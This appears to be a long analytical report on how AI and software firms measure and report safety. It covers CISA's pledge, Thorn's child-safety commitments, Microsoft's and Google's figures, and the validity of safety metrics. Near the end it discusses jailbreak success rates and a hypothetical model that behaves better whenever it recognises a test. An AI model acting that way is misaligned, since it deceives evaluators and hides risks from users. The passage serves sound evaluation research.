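If a signer can make measurable progress, it "should" document it publicly within the year. If it can't, CISA only encourages it to tell the agency, within the same year, what it tried and what got in the way, and to publish its approach so others can learn from it. So the duty to publish is weakest for companies with bad news. A company writing its own scheme can do better by publishing every result on the same page by the same deadline, as the chatbot company does.

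#### Who signed and who reported

The pledge had 68 signers at launch and 248 after six months, according to The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. By July 2026 it had 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

Far fewer companies reported results than signed the pledge. Six months in, Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the pledge, put the number of concrete reports at "maybe 15 or so", about 6% of signers, though no company had reached its deadline by then. In mid-2025, after the first signers' year had ended, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies. The list was incomplete, as it omitted Okta and Sophos, which had both described their progress to journalists.

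Some of the results had numbers, which The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* collected at the halfway mark:

- Amazon Web Services said that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time since April 2024. It gave no total number of customers, and the count starts the month before the pledge existed.
- Okta, which sells login systems, said that 91% of administrative users had MFA and that its target was 100% of "Workforce administrators". This is the most useful of the figures because it comes with a target, although the two groups may not be quite the same.
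- Fortinet switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said that this had "measurably increased" the uptake of patches, without giving the measurement.
- Sophos said that it had met the "core requirements" of all seven goals. It also set dates for further work, such as more logging features by the following July.

In a July 2025 report, Sophos said that it had made progress on all seven goals but had not fully realised every one. Both statements could be accurate, because the pledge calls for progress and doesn't define when most of the goals are complete. Microsoft's April 2025 report on its own security programme led with a measure of activity, the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

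#### What critics said

Signers liked the pledge's flexibility. Okta's security chief praised goals that were "reachable, clearly articulated, and universally applicable". The goals were reachable partly because the industry had helped to soften them. Executives pushed back on CISA's original version, which contained firmer commitments, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies what companies report. Cable said the agency probably wouldn't remove companies that did nothing, because the public should be able to see who had failed to follow through. This is reasonable if the list of reports is complete, but if it isn't, readers can't tell a company that did nothing from one that CISA missed. Cable also planned to have a civil-society organisation judge progress, so that CISA would not be both organiser and judge. He left at the end of the Biden administration,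 and the other two senior advisers who led the programme announced their resignations in April 2025. The initiative has survived in name, and a CISA official tied the July 2026 advice on vulnerability reports to it (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

The harshest judgement came in September 2026, when Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) described years of voluntary pledges as having "underdelivered". CISA's review found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. This shows that the problem persists, but it is weak evidence about the pledge's effect, because the catalogue includes flaws in products from companies that never signed and in software that predates the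 pledge. A fairer test would compare signers' new products with their older ones, or with those of similar companies that did not sign.

### The child-safety commitments

Thorn launched its commitments in April 2024 with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with technology and society. Eleven companies have signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Three principles follow a model through its life, and each has three sub-principles:

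- **Develop:** keep abuse material out of training data, stress-test models, and make AI-generated content traceable.
- **Deploy:** protect products from abusive content and conduct, host models responsibly, and encourage developers to take ownership of safety.
- **Maintain:** stop services from spreading harmful tools, invest in research, and fight abuse material on the company's own platforms.

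For the report covering April 2024 to April 2025, Thorn let companies choose how much to disclose. They could link to reports they had already published, answer a survey about their actions and results, or do both. Those that answered the survey could also accept an analysis of what they had promised but not yet done, which Thorn printed under the heading "Not Yet Implemented". The counts in the table are totals of the items under that heading.

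| Company | Answered the survey | Gap analysis | Items not yet implemented | Gave "impact metrics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Yes | All nine sub-principles | 8 | Yes |
| Invoke | Yes | All nine | 6 | Yes |
| Metaphysic | Yes | All nine | 3 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Seven of nine | 9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, and linked its own report | None | Not assessed | Yes |
| Google | Yes, and linked its own report | None | Not assessed | No, but its answers contain figures |
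| Meta | Yes | None | Not assessed | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | None | Not assessed | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | No, only linked their own reports | None | Not assessed | No |

The gap lists are the best part of the report because they are specific. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, had no detection for known abuse images that users might upload. Civitai did not test new models for this risk before hosting them. Mistral had nothing in place to detect abusive output from its cloud service. Mistral has no gap analysis for two sub-principles, including the one about training data, for which it gave its figure of 100%.

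A finding of no gap can also mean that a duty did not apply. For example, Civitai and Invoke have no gap on cleaning their own training data because neither trains its own models.

#### Reading the figures

Thorn states that it did not confirm, investigate or audit any of the information. The figures are therefore unverified self-reports, and several would be hard to interpret even if every company counted honestly.

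Anthropic detected 859 instances of abuse material in what users uploaded and reported them all to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. This shows that its detection works at least some of the time, but not how much it misses. Civitai found 191 abusive images among its models' outputs, using detectors that it rates at 75% to 80% accurate. Invoke's report of no attempts to upload models built to produce abuse images is even harder to interpret, because Invoke can count attempts only on its hosted service and has no data from the free version that people run on their own computers.

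Most of the counts are cumulative from the day a company joined, so they should only rise. To see a trend, readers have to subtract each report's count from the next one's, using the earlier results on Thorn's progress page (2025). Invoke had detected 73 abusive prompts by October 2024, 2,822 by January 2025 and 3,302 by the annual report, which means 2,749 new cases in the first period and 480 in the second. Invoke mentioned a significant drop in the latest quarter. But the earlier jump came as it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, so it may have been detecting a larger share of the same behaviour.

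Two of Civitai's figures look odd. By October 2024, it had prevented more than 400 uploads of models built to produce abuse images, yet the annual report gives 380 since it joined. The total could not have fallen unless the definition or counting method changed. Civitai also reported 338,292 abusive prompts and 1,691,460 warning messages to users, explaining that warnings appear earlier in its process than confirmed detections. But the second number is exactly five times the first, which suggests that it was calculated rather than counted.

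In its summary of the year, Thorn lists hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts, hundreds of removed models and millions of warnings, and concludes that safety by design is effective when companies apply it with "intention and rigor". The counts show that companies were acting on a real problem. To show that safety by design worked, Thorn would also need to know how many attempts succeeded and whether that number fell.

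#### What frequent reporting revealed

According to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that all the companies report every three months. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed, while others would report only once a year. The quarterly reports showed periods without progress, which annual reports tend to hide. In October 2024, Civitai reported no progress since July because of other priorities. Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, also reported no progress that October, citing a funding round, and again reported none in January 2025.

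Metaphysic had also said it would begin regular red teaming in early 2025. The annual report, published that October, still lists this as intended but not yet implemented. Thorn has since moved every company to annual reports, so a missed date like this could now go unnoticed for longer.

Thorn's progress page listed no second annual report as of August 2026. The organisation has worked on standards instead. It led a working group at the engineering body IEEE that voted in September 2025 to send a draft standard on the subject to ballot, and it has published a safety protocol with the UK's AI Security Institute. Standards could eventually let outside auditors check what companies now report about themselves, but they don't replace a second year of results.

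### What each scheme let companies leave out

CISA gave every signer the same seven goals and a deadline, so anyone could ask a company after a year what it had done. It did not require a common starting value or method of measurement. Two companies could report on the same goal using different products and metrics, and neither had to list what remained unfinished.

Thorn published lists of companies' unfinished work, but only with each company's agreement and without completion dates. The four companies that agreed are much less widely known than most of the others. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reach far more people, and none has such a list. Thorn also supplies detection tools to companies it reports on. OpenAI uses them and Mistral used to, which is another reason to have someone else check the results.

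A company setting up its own scheme can combine CISA's fixed goals and deadline with Thorn's list of unfinished work, and give every item on the list a date. In one entry, the chatbot company might state that safety tests cover 14 of its 20 features, name the other six, and promise to test them by 30 September.

A scheme that covers several companies can also put the more open ones at a disadvantage. Thorn's report lists nine gaps for Mistral and none for Meta, because Mistral let Thorn look for them and Meta did not. A reader who skims the report could easily conclude that Meta is further ahead. Printing "not assessed" under the heading where other companies' gaps appear would make that mistake harder.

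## Choosing the metrics

Once a company has set its milestones, it has to choose the numbers that will show whether its safeguards work. For the strict content setting on teenagers' accounts, the chatbot company could publish any of these:

- the number of safety tests it ran, which is an activity measure
- the share of teenage accounts with the setting on, which is a coverage measure
- the share of difficult test conversations in which the setting held, which is an effectiveness measure
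- the number of teenagers who saw sexual content anyway, which is an outcome measure

The number of tests is the easiest metric to collect but the weakest evidence that teenagers are protected. The number of teenagers who saw sexual content is the strongest evidence, but the company will learn of only some cases.

NIST's guide to security measurement, SP 800-55, by Schroeder and colleagues, also covers efficiency, such as how quickly staff fix a fault. An earlier edition, from 2008, advises organisations to begin with implementation measures, which show how much of a safeguard is in place, and to concentrate on effectiveness, efficiency and impact once those measures reach 100% and stay there. Impact means the effect on the organisation's own mission, so an AI company using these categories also has to measure harm to people outside the company.

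### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator shows that a safeguard is weakening before anyone is harmed, while a lagging indicator records harm or failure after it has happened. The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, recommends using them in pairs. Its guide *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) is for chemical plants and other sites where one failure can kill many people, but other enterprises that need similar assurance can use the same method.

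The company first lists its main safeguards and decides what result each one should produce. The lagging indicator shows when a safeguard has not produced that result. The company then identifies the parts of the safeguard that must not fail, and the leading indicator shows whether staff are maintaining them. HSE puts the steps in this order, so the company knows what it wants from a safeguard before it starts counting maintenance work.

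| Safeguard | Lagging indicator | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and alarms that stop a chemical tank from overfilling | Number of times the tank was filled above its limit | Share of instruments and alarms that staff inspected on schedule |
| Strict content setting on teenagers' accounts | Confirmed cases of banned content reaching an account with the setting on | Share of model updates for which the team retested the setting before release |

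The two numbers are more useful together than alone. If the team retests the setting before every update and banned content still gets through, the test is probably missing something. If the team often skips the test and no cases turn up, the company may have been lucky or may be failing to detect them.

A lagging indicator can measure events that happen before anyone is injured. Slides from UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, recommend choosing the smallest event that staff can detect, such as a tank going over its limit well before anything leaks. Another indicator in the slides is how often a plant needs its emergency safety systems. An AI company could count how often the model writes a harmful reply that the last filter blocks before the user sees it. A rising share of blocked replies may show that the model's training is working less well.

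However, a chatbot has no physical limit like a chemical tank's, so the company has to write its own rule for what counts as a deviation. The indicator will be only as good as that rule. HSE also assumes that a company using the guide already has suitable safety systems. Pairing indicators can reveal that an existing safeguard is failing, but not that the company lacks a safeguard it needs.

#### What went wrong at BP

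An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. The panel that investigated BP's safety practices criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators, which it thought had left BP less able to notice worsening conditions. BP was tracking injuries that kept employees away from work. In *Thinking about process safety*, Hopkins (2009) argues that the problem with this number was that it measured everyday accidents, such as falls, rather than the risk of an explosion, and not that it lagged.

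Hopkins is probably right, since a leading indicator for falls, such as the share of staff trained to use ladders, would have been no better at warning of an explosion. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, also warns that lost-time injuries don't show whether a plant has a process safety problem. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators*, a regulator's paper on offshore oil and gas, rejects the idea that a company can control major accidents by tracking minor ones, and recommends that each company base its indicators on its own major risks. For an AI company, fewer complaints about rude replies would not be evidence that its model refuses to help with a biological weapon. The company therefore has to decide which risk to measure before it chooses between leading and lagging indicators.

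Leading indicators can also create too much confidence. IChemE points out that they give a company time to act but don't predict the future.

### Counts and rates

A rate compares a count with a total. In 2024, Microsoft announced that its responsible AI team had grown from 350 people to 400, but it didn't say how many people worked on AI in total. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that responsible AI made up at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. More than half of the 400 worked on responsible AI full-time, so the group assumed the equivalent of 300 full-time jobs and divided that by an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. The result is rough because it combines an assumption with a year-old total from another source. Microsoft could have published a better figure, and companies that report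 a count without a total should expect critics to estimate the total themselves.

Rates can mislead too. Suppose the chatbot company confirms 40 cases of banned content reaching teenagers in a year when it has one million teenage accounts. The next year it confirms 60 cases among two million accounts. The rate has fallen from 4 to 3 per 100,000 accounts, which suggests that the safeguard has improved, but 20 more teenagers have seen the content. The company should therefore publish both the number of cases and the number of accounts, from which readers can work out the rate.

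The choice of denominator also matters. A teenager may send thousands of messages a year, so a rate per message will be far smaller than a rate per account. Rates are of little use for rare and severe events, such as deaths, and a company does better to publish the number of events and describe each one.

### The figures in Microsoft's 2026 report

Microsoft gives several company-wide figures in its 2026 transparency report. The table covers five of the most prominent.

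| Figure | Type | What it shows | What is missing | What would answer the safety question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity, leading | Teams bring high-risk projects to the reviewers | The number of projects that should have had a review | The share of those projects reviewed before release, and how many the reviewers changed or stopped |
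| Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity, leading | The review process handles a large volume of work | The number of generative AI releases | The share of releases reviewed beforehand, and the serious faults that reviewers missed |
| More than 100 red-team operations in 2025, 1.5 times the year before | Activity, leading | The central team did more testing | The number of high-risk products and models released | The share tested, and the share of serious findings fixed before release |
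| 99% of employees completed the business-conduct course | Coverage, leading | Almost everyone took a course that includes responsible AI | The number of staff who build or release AI, and their completion rate | The share of those staff who can tell which sample projects need a review |
| More than 11,000 submissions to the security response centre in 2025 | Count of reports, lagging | People report problems, and Microsoft has a place to receive them | The number of users, and the number of reports about AI | Confirmed serious faults per million users, and the time taken to fix them |

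The first four are what SP 800-55 calls implementation measures. None of the five shows how well a safeguard works or how long a repair takes, although Microsoft mentions stronger capabilities for responding to incidents faster.

#### Reviews

A project needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. An AI system that decides which patients get healthcare first would qualify. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, so it averaged between 220 and 240 a year before July 2025. The latest total is about twice that. The rise could mean that Microsoft is building more high-risk products, that staff have become better at recognising them, or both, and these explanations have very different implications for safety.

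Microsoft also doesn't report what the reviews led to. It says that one team, responsible for a customer-service agent on its website, halts deployment if the agent falls short of its quality standards, but it doesn't say how often this has happened. If reviewers never stopped or changed anything in 450 cases, readers would want to know why.

In different places, Microsoft describes the larger total, nearly 2,500, as reviews of products and features, releases it assessed, and cases teams submitted for guidance. These could be three different numbers, because a team might submit a case and then abandon the product, or submit one case for several features.

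Microsoft now sorts these cases by asking employees a few factual questions, and the system uses the answers to decide which requirements apply. Microsoft has also added quality checks to this process. A useful figure would be the share of cases in which those checks moved a product to a higher risk level, because it would show how often the first answers understated the risk.

#### Tests of safeguards

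Microsoft's 2026 report describes tests of individual products, but mostly without results. Before Microsoft released its image generator MAI-Image-2, staff looked through more than 2,000 generated images. Microsoft reports that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Staff must have had a count, or something close to one, to reach that judgement. Readers might well call either five images (0.25% of 2,000) or 40 (2%) a very small number.

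The previous year's report, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), was more precise in places. Testers found that a Phi-4 model, one of the company's small language models, guessed at sensitive personal attributes from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. Adding an instruction not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. This is the best kind of effectiveness figure because it has a baseline, a result and a named safeguard. But the lower rate applies only where developers include the instruction, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. For the earlier Phi-3 models, Microsoft reported an average reduction of 75% in harmful content but gave no starting rate alongside it.

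A safeguard can also block too much. While testing MAI-Image-1, the previous version of the image generator, the team found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, so they made the filter stricter. This caused some wrongful blocking, which the team accepted because of the risk to children. That seems reasonable, but Microsoft doesn't report how much risky images fell or wrongful blocks rose, so readers can't judge the trade-off. A company that publishes only how much its filter catches can improve that number by blocking more.

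#### Reports of problems

Of the 11,000 submissions to the security response centre, Microsoft escalated more than 600, roughly 5%, to full AI safety or security cases. The company doesn't make clear whether all 11,000 concerned AI. If they include ordinary software flaws, the 5% is not the share of AI reports that proved worth investigating.

A chart divides the cases by type. About 40% were not a vulnerability, not a safety harm, or not reproducible by staff. Another 13% fell under "AI-derived harm", which would be about 78 of 600 cases. This may be the report's closest thing to an outcome measure, but it doesn't show how serious the cases were. Microsoft also warns that the underlying data are noisy and that readers should treat the chart as a guide to trends.

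Trends in the number of submissions are also hard to interpret, because the number can rise just because more people are looking for faults, as CISA warned about software flaws. A company that made reporting difficult would have a lower number.

Microsoft gives a fuller account of one case, in which outside researchers found that attackers could use its assistant Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries kept elsewhere and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or harmed a customer. The number of entries measures effort, but customers need to know what the search found and have some idea of whether it would have detected harm if any had occurred.

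#### One percentage, two totals

Microsoft applies its figure of about 30% for work related to AI agents to two different totals. In its overview of trends and its detailed account of the Sensitive Uses programme, more than 30% of roughly 450 Sensitive Use cases concerned agents (about 135 cases). In its summary of the year, 30% of nearly 2,500 generative AI releases concerned agents (about 750 releases).

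Both statements could be true, but the summary may have applied the percentage to the wrong total. The detailed account supports only the smaller total, and the summary doesn't say what share of Sensitive Use cases involved agents. Readers can't tell from the report whether this is an error. Anyone who quotes "30% of reviews involved agents" could misstate the number of those reviews by a factor of more than five.

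Microsoft also reports that nearly 21% of the Sensitive Use cases involving custom products for particular customers concerned healthcare and life sciences. Custom products make up nearly 30% of all Sensitive Use cases, so the healthcare and life sciences share is about 28 cases, or 6% of the total. Printing the number of cases beside each percentage would prevent both confusions.

#### Figures from different periods

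The two review totals cover July 2025 to June 2026, while the red-team and security figures cover January to December 2025. These periods overlap by only six months, so comparing the figures could easily lead to a false conclusion.

Comparing red-team operations with generative AI cases can show whether testing has kept up with the number of products, provided that growth in both is measured over the same period. In 2024, Microsoft carried out 67 operations and received more than 1,300 cases, or about five operations for every 100 cases. The 2026 report gives about 100 operations and 2,500 cases, or four for every 100. The operations grew by half over one year, while the cases had 18 months to grow. At a steady rate, the cases grew by about 55% a year, almost as fast as the operations, so most of the apparent decline in testing comes from comparing different periods.

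Even if the dates matched, the ratio would be only a rough guide, because the central red team focuses on high-risk products and one operation may be much larger than another.

### Following Microsoft's figures from year to year

Readers can see a trend only if a company publishes the same metric in successive reports. According to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft's 2024 report gave a training completion rate of 99% for 2023. In the same report, Microsoft counted 33 Transparency Notes, which explain its AI services to customers.

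| Figure | Earlier reports | 2026 report | Can readers follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training completion | 99% in 2023 and 99% by January 2025 | 99% | Yes, but it has almost no room to rise |
| Red-team operations | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 | Yes |
| Generative AI cases | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 | Roughly, since neither period includes the first half of 2025 |
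| Sensitive Use cases | 77% involved generative AI in 2024, with no total beside it | More than 450, of which over 30% concerned agents | No, because the total and the share describe different things |
| Documents for customers | 33 Transparency Notes since 2019 | 20 application and platform cards since January 2026 | No, because Microsoft introduced new types of document |
| Responsible AI staff | 400, up from 350 | No total | No |

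The red-team figure is the easiest to follow. "Increased 1.5x" could mean that the total grew to 1.5 times its old size or that it rose by 150%. The earlier number was 67, and 67 multiplied by 1.5 is about 100, so Microsoft must mean the first.

But the older report also included a coverage measure, which is more useful than the count. Microsoft stated that its 2024 red team operations covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every Phi model it released, or 100% of two defined groups. The 2026 report has a higher count, which shows that the red team did more work, but it has no equivalent statement about what that work covered.

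The training figure has the opposite weakness. It has stayed the same for three reports, as expected when almost everyone takes a compulsory course. Following the advice in the 2008 edition of SP 800-55, Microsoft should keep the figure as a minimum and focus on measuring what staff can do after the training. Its other training figures don't measure this either. The 2025 report gives 6,798 attendees across seven sessions, which may count the same person several times, and 1,020 "unique attendees" at another event. If a company must publish attendance, the number of different people is the better figure.

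Some metrics are easy to track but barely worth tracking. The 2024 report counted 30 responsible AI tools for customers, with more than 100 features, and the 2025 report counted 30 tools with more than 155. More features may help customers, but they don't necessarily make a tool safer.

### Google's reports

Google publishes fewer safety figures. The main one in its 2026 report is a count of exercises by its Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for harmful outputs. The team completed more than 350 in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Like Microsoft's total, this count measures activity. Both companies leave out how many products needed testing, how many serious problems their teams found, and how many of those they fixed before launch.

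Google's count of tests is three and a half times Microsoft's, but neither company defines its unit closely enough for the two to be compared. Google counts exercises by a team that specialises in content, and Microsoft counts operations by a central team that also tests security.

Google calls Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and says that the model went through its most comprehensive set of safety evaluations. The second claim is about the amount of testing, and more testing doesn't imply better results. Google does claim that the model flatters users less, resists prompt injection better and offers more protection against misuse for cyberattacks. The report links to more technical documents but gives no numbers itself for any of these improvements. For prompt injection, one sentence with the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemini 3 and against the previous model in the same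 test would have been enough.

Google is much more specific about the benefits of AI. Its report describes a project in Nigeria in which flood forecasts triggered cash payments to more than 3,250 households before the water arrived, and food insecurity fell by 90%. That is an outcome measure with a stated population. Even so, the report gives two totals for flood forecast coverage, 700 million people in the foreword and more than two billion on a later page. Google may be counting different things, but it doesn't explain the difference.

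The 2026 report doesn't update the 2025 report's totals for research papers and spending on AI education, so the earlier report is little help in establishing a trend. To judge whether Google's products became safer between the two reports, a reader has to rely on Google's description.

### The case for activity figures

Activity figures dominate these reports, and companies have good reasons to publish them. They take little work to produce, because a company that logs its reviews can total them in minutes. Measuring a failure rate reliably requires a test, a set of difficult cases, and people or software to grade the answers.

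Counts of completed reviews are easy to audit. An outside auditor could pick 50 of Microsoft's 450 Sensitive Use reviews at random and ask to see the files. To check a failure rate, the auditor would need access to the model, the test and the grading rules, and some of the test material might be dangerous or illegal to share.

The strongest argument for publishing activity figures, such as the number of red-team operations, is probably that they can be disclosed without helping attackers. Microsoft observed in its 2025 report that attackers often exploit differences between the safety systems of different AI products, so a table of failure rates for every product and type of attack could show them where to start.

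Measures of activity can also be valid leading indicators. A second set of slides from UKOPA (2025) suggests tracking the percentage of a planned programme completed and the percentage of agreed actions closed. Both measure work done against a plan, so they can reveal a shortfall. An AI company could do the same with its red-team findings by publishing the share of agreed fixes that engineers finished on time.

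A fall in activity can be informative even without a plan. If Microsoft reported 20 red-team operations next year instead of 100, customers would have good reason to ask why. A rise is much weaker evidence, because it may only reflect more products.

These arguments justify publishing activity figures, but not publishing them alone. The concern about attackers applies much less to a single rate for a broad category than to detailed results. OpenAI published a 91% success rate on self-harm conversations without giving anyone a method for causing failures, and Microsoft published its 27% and 0.4% figures for Phi-4. If a result would expose an unfixed weakness, the company can fix it first, then publish the rates from before and after the fix. Cost is a better excuse for a small company than for Microsoft or Google, which already run the tests.

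### Choosing a small, balanced set

A company can choose its metrics in an afternoon if the people who run the safeguards are in the room. The order below follows HSE's and puts results before routine work.

1. **Choose three safeguards.** Start from the harms that would be most serious or most common in this product, and pick the main protection against each. The chatbot company might choose the strict content setting for teenagers, the response to users at risk of suicide, and the limits on what its agent can do with email.
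2. **Give each safeguard a lagging indicator.** Use the earliest failure that staff can detect in real use. For the agent, this could be any email that it sent without the user's approval, whether or not the email did any damage.
3. **Add a leading indicator.** Find the task on which the safeguard most depends and measure how often staff do it properly and on time. For the agent, this could be the share of new tools that the team tested alongside the existing ones before release.
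4. **Add a test result with its cost.** Publish how often the safeguard failed in testing and how often it blocked something harmless. An agent that refuses to send any email will never send a wrong one.
5. **Write down the count, the total and the dates.** Use the same period for every figure, and define the unit so that a new employee would count it in the same way.
6. **Ask what would happen if each number got worse.** Somebody should be able to name the decision that would follow, such as delaying a release or switching off a tool. If nobody can, leave the number out of the set.

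Four numbers for each of three safeguards makes twelve, which fit on one page. The company can still publish its totals of reviews, training sessions and red-team exercises, but as background.

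## Testing whether a metric measures safety and survives becoming a target

Suppose the chatbot company reports that its strict content setting held in 96% of difficult test conversations. That score depends partly on how hard the test was, how leniently the grading software marked it, and how closely the engineers had studied the questions, although parents will take it as a measure of how well the app protects their children. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is named for. A company should check a metric's validity before publishing a number, and again once bonuses or reputations depend on that number.

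### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI face the same difficulty, and they adapt a social-science framework with four levels. For the teenage content setting, the levels would be:

1. **The background concept.** This is everything people might mean by protecting teenagers from sexual content. Some parents would include sex education and others would not.
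2. **The explicit definition.** The company chooses one meaning and ties it to things it can observe, such as replies that describe sexual acts in detail or that flirt with the user. It also decides how these combine, for example that any one of them makes the conversation a failure.
3. **The instruments.** These are the test conversations, the grading instructions, the people or software that grade, and the formula for the score.
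4. **The measurement.** This is the 96%.

Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third, skipping the written definition. Without one, nobody can tell whether a dispute about a score is about what safety means or whether the test works. A written definition also lets people without technical training take part. In the paper's running example, a team measures text that demeans social groups by counting patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", a gap that checking the software would not reveal.

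The paper describes seven kinds of evidence about validity. The last column of the table applies them to the content setting.

| Kind of validity | Question | A check the company could make |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Ask a colleague to read the definition and some graded replies |
| Content | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Ask teenagers and child-safety specialists what is missing, such as slang or role-play |
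| Convergent | Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same thing? | Have specialists grade a sample by hand |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Compare it with a score for swearing, in case the test mostly detects rudeness |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | Test a copy of the chatbot with the setting off, which should do much worse |
| Predictive | Does it forecast something outside the test? | See whether versions with worse scores draw more complaints from parents |
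| Consequential | What happens because people use it? | Look for sex education that the setting has begun to block |

The company can combine some of these checks in one experiment. It first weakens the safeguard in a test copy, for example by switching off the filter in a tenth of conversations. If the score doesn't fall, it can't detect a failing safeguard. The company then changes something unrelated to safety, such as the length or formality of the replies. If the score changes, it is partly measuring style.

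Wallach and colleagues ask for stronger evidence of validity when the stakes are higher, and for fresh evidence whenever a team uses a test in a new setting, but they set no pass mark. A test that the company wrote for American teenagers, for example, may miss most of the relevant slang in Brazil. Their position paper offers good questions but no evidence that companies that ask them get better scores.

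### Attack success rates and AI judges

Microsoft wrote in its 2026 report that its researchers had found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations where one AI system judges another's output. Two of the papers it cites explain these gaps.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a red team gets a model to fulfil. A company might use this rate to show that a new model is safer than the last. The comparison works only if both rates accurately measure the same thing. Red teams often compare rates that measure different things, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

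In one study that the paper re-examines, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2, a Meta model, and an older method on 31%. The new method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most harmful one, while the older method generated a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the number of attempts could account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a different set of requests on a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They made each request 50 times, using a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different grader.

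Some of the requests may not be harmful, and a high "attack success" rate on those may mean only that the model is helpful. That second set contains 160 requests that are supposed to break AI companies' rules, and one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They judged seven to be borderline and two to be clearly harmless.

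Errors by the grader can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each give 50 harmful replies and 50 harmless ones, and the same automated grader marks 80 of each model's 100 replies correctly:

| | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| Second model | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

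The second model looks 14 points worse because the grader flags its replies more readily. Researchers testing Claude 2.1 found a similar problem: their graders often mistook one of its safe ways of replying for a harmful answer, but rarely did so with other models. A company comparing two versions of its chatbot should therefore measure the grader's errors on each version separately, especially if the new one refuses in a different style. OpenAI's 91% for self-harm conversations came from an automated grader, so the separate comparison by clinicians is useful.

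Evaluators normally check an AI judge against human ratings. They ask several people to rate each reply, combine the ratings into one answer that they treat as correct, and pick the judge that matches it most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that many replies have no single correct rating. Whether a remark is toxic may depend on the reader's culture. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to choose one, and people may settle such cases differently from an AI judge.

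The researchers had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments from a public dataset. The judge they selected by the usual method performed as much as 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguity. That figure comes from one dataset and is weak evidence of the error in a typical evaluation, but the remedy is easy enough to adopt anyway. A company can let raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or add a "maybe" option.

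A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Microsoft describes research in which reasoning models were more likely to comply with harmful requests that looked hypothetical or free of consequences. For those models, an artificial test would overstate the danger of real use. A model that behaved better whenever it noticed a test would seem safer than it is, which is worse for users because nobody would look for the problem.

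### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that many models take, follow general ability.

The researchers began with 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of results on which the models differed most, and took each model's position on that mix as its capability score. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means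 more capable models tend to score as less safe.

Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general ability about as well as tests designed to measure it. The two scores' correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A company could therefore raise both scores by training a bigger model and call the rise progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

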